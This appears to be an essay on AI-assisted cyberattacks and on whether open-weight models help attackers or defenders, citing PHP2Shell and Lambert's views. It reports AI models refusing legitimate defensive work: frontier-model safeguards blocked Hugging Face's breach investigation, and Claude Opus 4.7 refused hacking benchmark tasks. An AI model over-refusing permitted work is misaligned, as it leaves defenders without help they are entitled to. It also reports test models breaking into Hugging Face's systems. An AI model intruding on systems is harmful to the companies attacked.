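Dream found Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, installed on the attacker's computers. It also found an AI hacking platform set up to use models from DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi series. The style of nearly 40 scripts suggested that AI had helped write them. This evidence doesn't show which model the attacker used for the important work. The attacker could have used the Chinese models through a hosted service instead of downloading them. The Kimi model was probably older than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had been available for only two days.

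Early reports of such attacks can be wrong. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, said that attackers had used PHP2Shell and AI agents against a European government agency. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) explains that Unit 42 later retracted the link to PHP2Shell because it couldn't confirm how the attackers had got in, although the attack did happen.

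*PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reports that by the end of October attackers had compromised Palo Alto Networks firewalls but no sites running WordPress, the widely used website software. More than 22.6 million exposed systems were potentially affected. Kaspersky's *PHP2Shell* (2026) counted nearly 30 million servers that were still unpatched two weeks after the patches came out. On 3 December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) was still asking whether PHP2Shell had been a real emergency or an overreaction, which suggests that no mass break-in had occurred.

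PHP2Shell suggests that skilled attackers can use a newly published flaw within days, while mass attacks can take much longer or never come. An exploit that works on one configuration may fail on most others. Better models could also shorten the delay before mass attacks by adapting an exploit to each target. The security firm Trail of Bits said it already had an unpublished exploit that worked against ordinary configurations, so the lack of mass attacks in the weeks after the patches doesn't show that the flaws were harmless.

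### Whether an open Mythos Preview would have been "fine"

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has changed his view of these risks as evidence came in. In April he argued in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* against the alarm about open weights, though he found this case harder than earlier ones, which involved more hypothetical dangers.

A few weeks before Black October, Lambert went further, writing that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more attacks, but as an acceleration rather than a sudden change in the level of risk. His main evidence was GLM-5.3, which he thought was equally capable. More than a month after Z.ai published its weights, he saw little public sign that much had changed.

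On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by this but was nervous about it, and that he was not a security expert. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for what was coming, and expected a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software. He also gave more credit to the AI safety researchers who had predicted instability but not disaster. He still thought people would muddle through and that open models help balance attack and defence.

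Lambert also points out that an exploit is only one part of an attack. Epoch AI's Firefox exploit worked when someone opened a malicious page, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit it. Criminals already have a lot of experience with this, but the extra step is still a good reason not to equate a benchmark score with harm.

GLM-5.3's first weeks are a poor test of what would have happened in April, because defenders had already used Mythos Preview for almost five months when Z.ai published the weights. Mozilla alone had fixed 271 flaws that the model found in Firefox. In April, attackers with the same model could have searched for those flaws before anyone fixed them. But maintainers of open-source software had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November. If attackers could easily use such flaws to cause widespread harm, we would expect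 to have seen more of it by now. The evidence supports Lambert's doubts about an immediate disaster better than his claim that an April release would have been fine.

### Open models in defence

Defenders can use downloadable models too. In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Hugging Face wanted to use AI in its investigation, but safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests, so it used the downloadable model GLM-5.2 instead, Axios reports. A DeepLearning.AI commentary, *when guardrails go wrong*, calls this a clear example of how open models make defence easier.

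In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the benchmark. Investigating an attack involves much of the same material as carrying one out, so a filter strict enough to stop attackers will also stop some defenders. Developers of closed models can reduce the problem by approving security teams in advance, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do, but a company without approval would still have to apply during an emergency.

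Open-weight models have other advantages for defenders. As AISI notes, an organisation can run one on its own computers without sending confidential data to the developer, and the developer can't change or withdraw it. Defenders who lost access to Mythos 5 because of the American directive in June could still use such a model.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated and that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't. An open model's usefulness to defenders depends on how quickly they can act on what it finds. Hugging Face has engineers who could use GLM-5.2 during a breach. But patching critical systems often requires physical access or a carefully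 staged rollout, as jyn.dev points out, and a better model for finding flaws doesn't speed that up.
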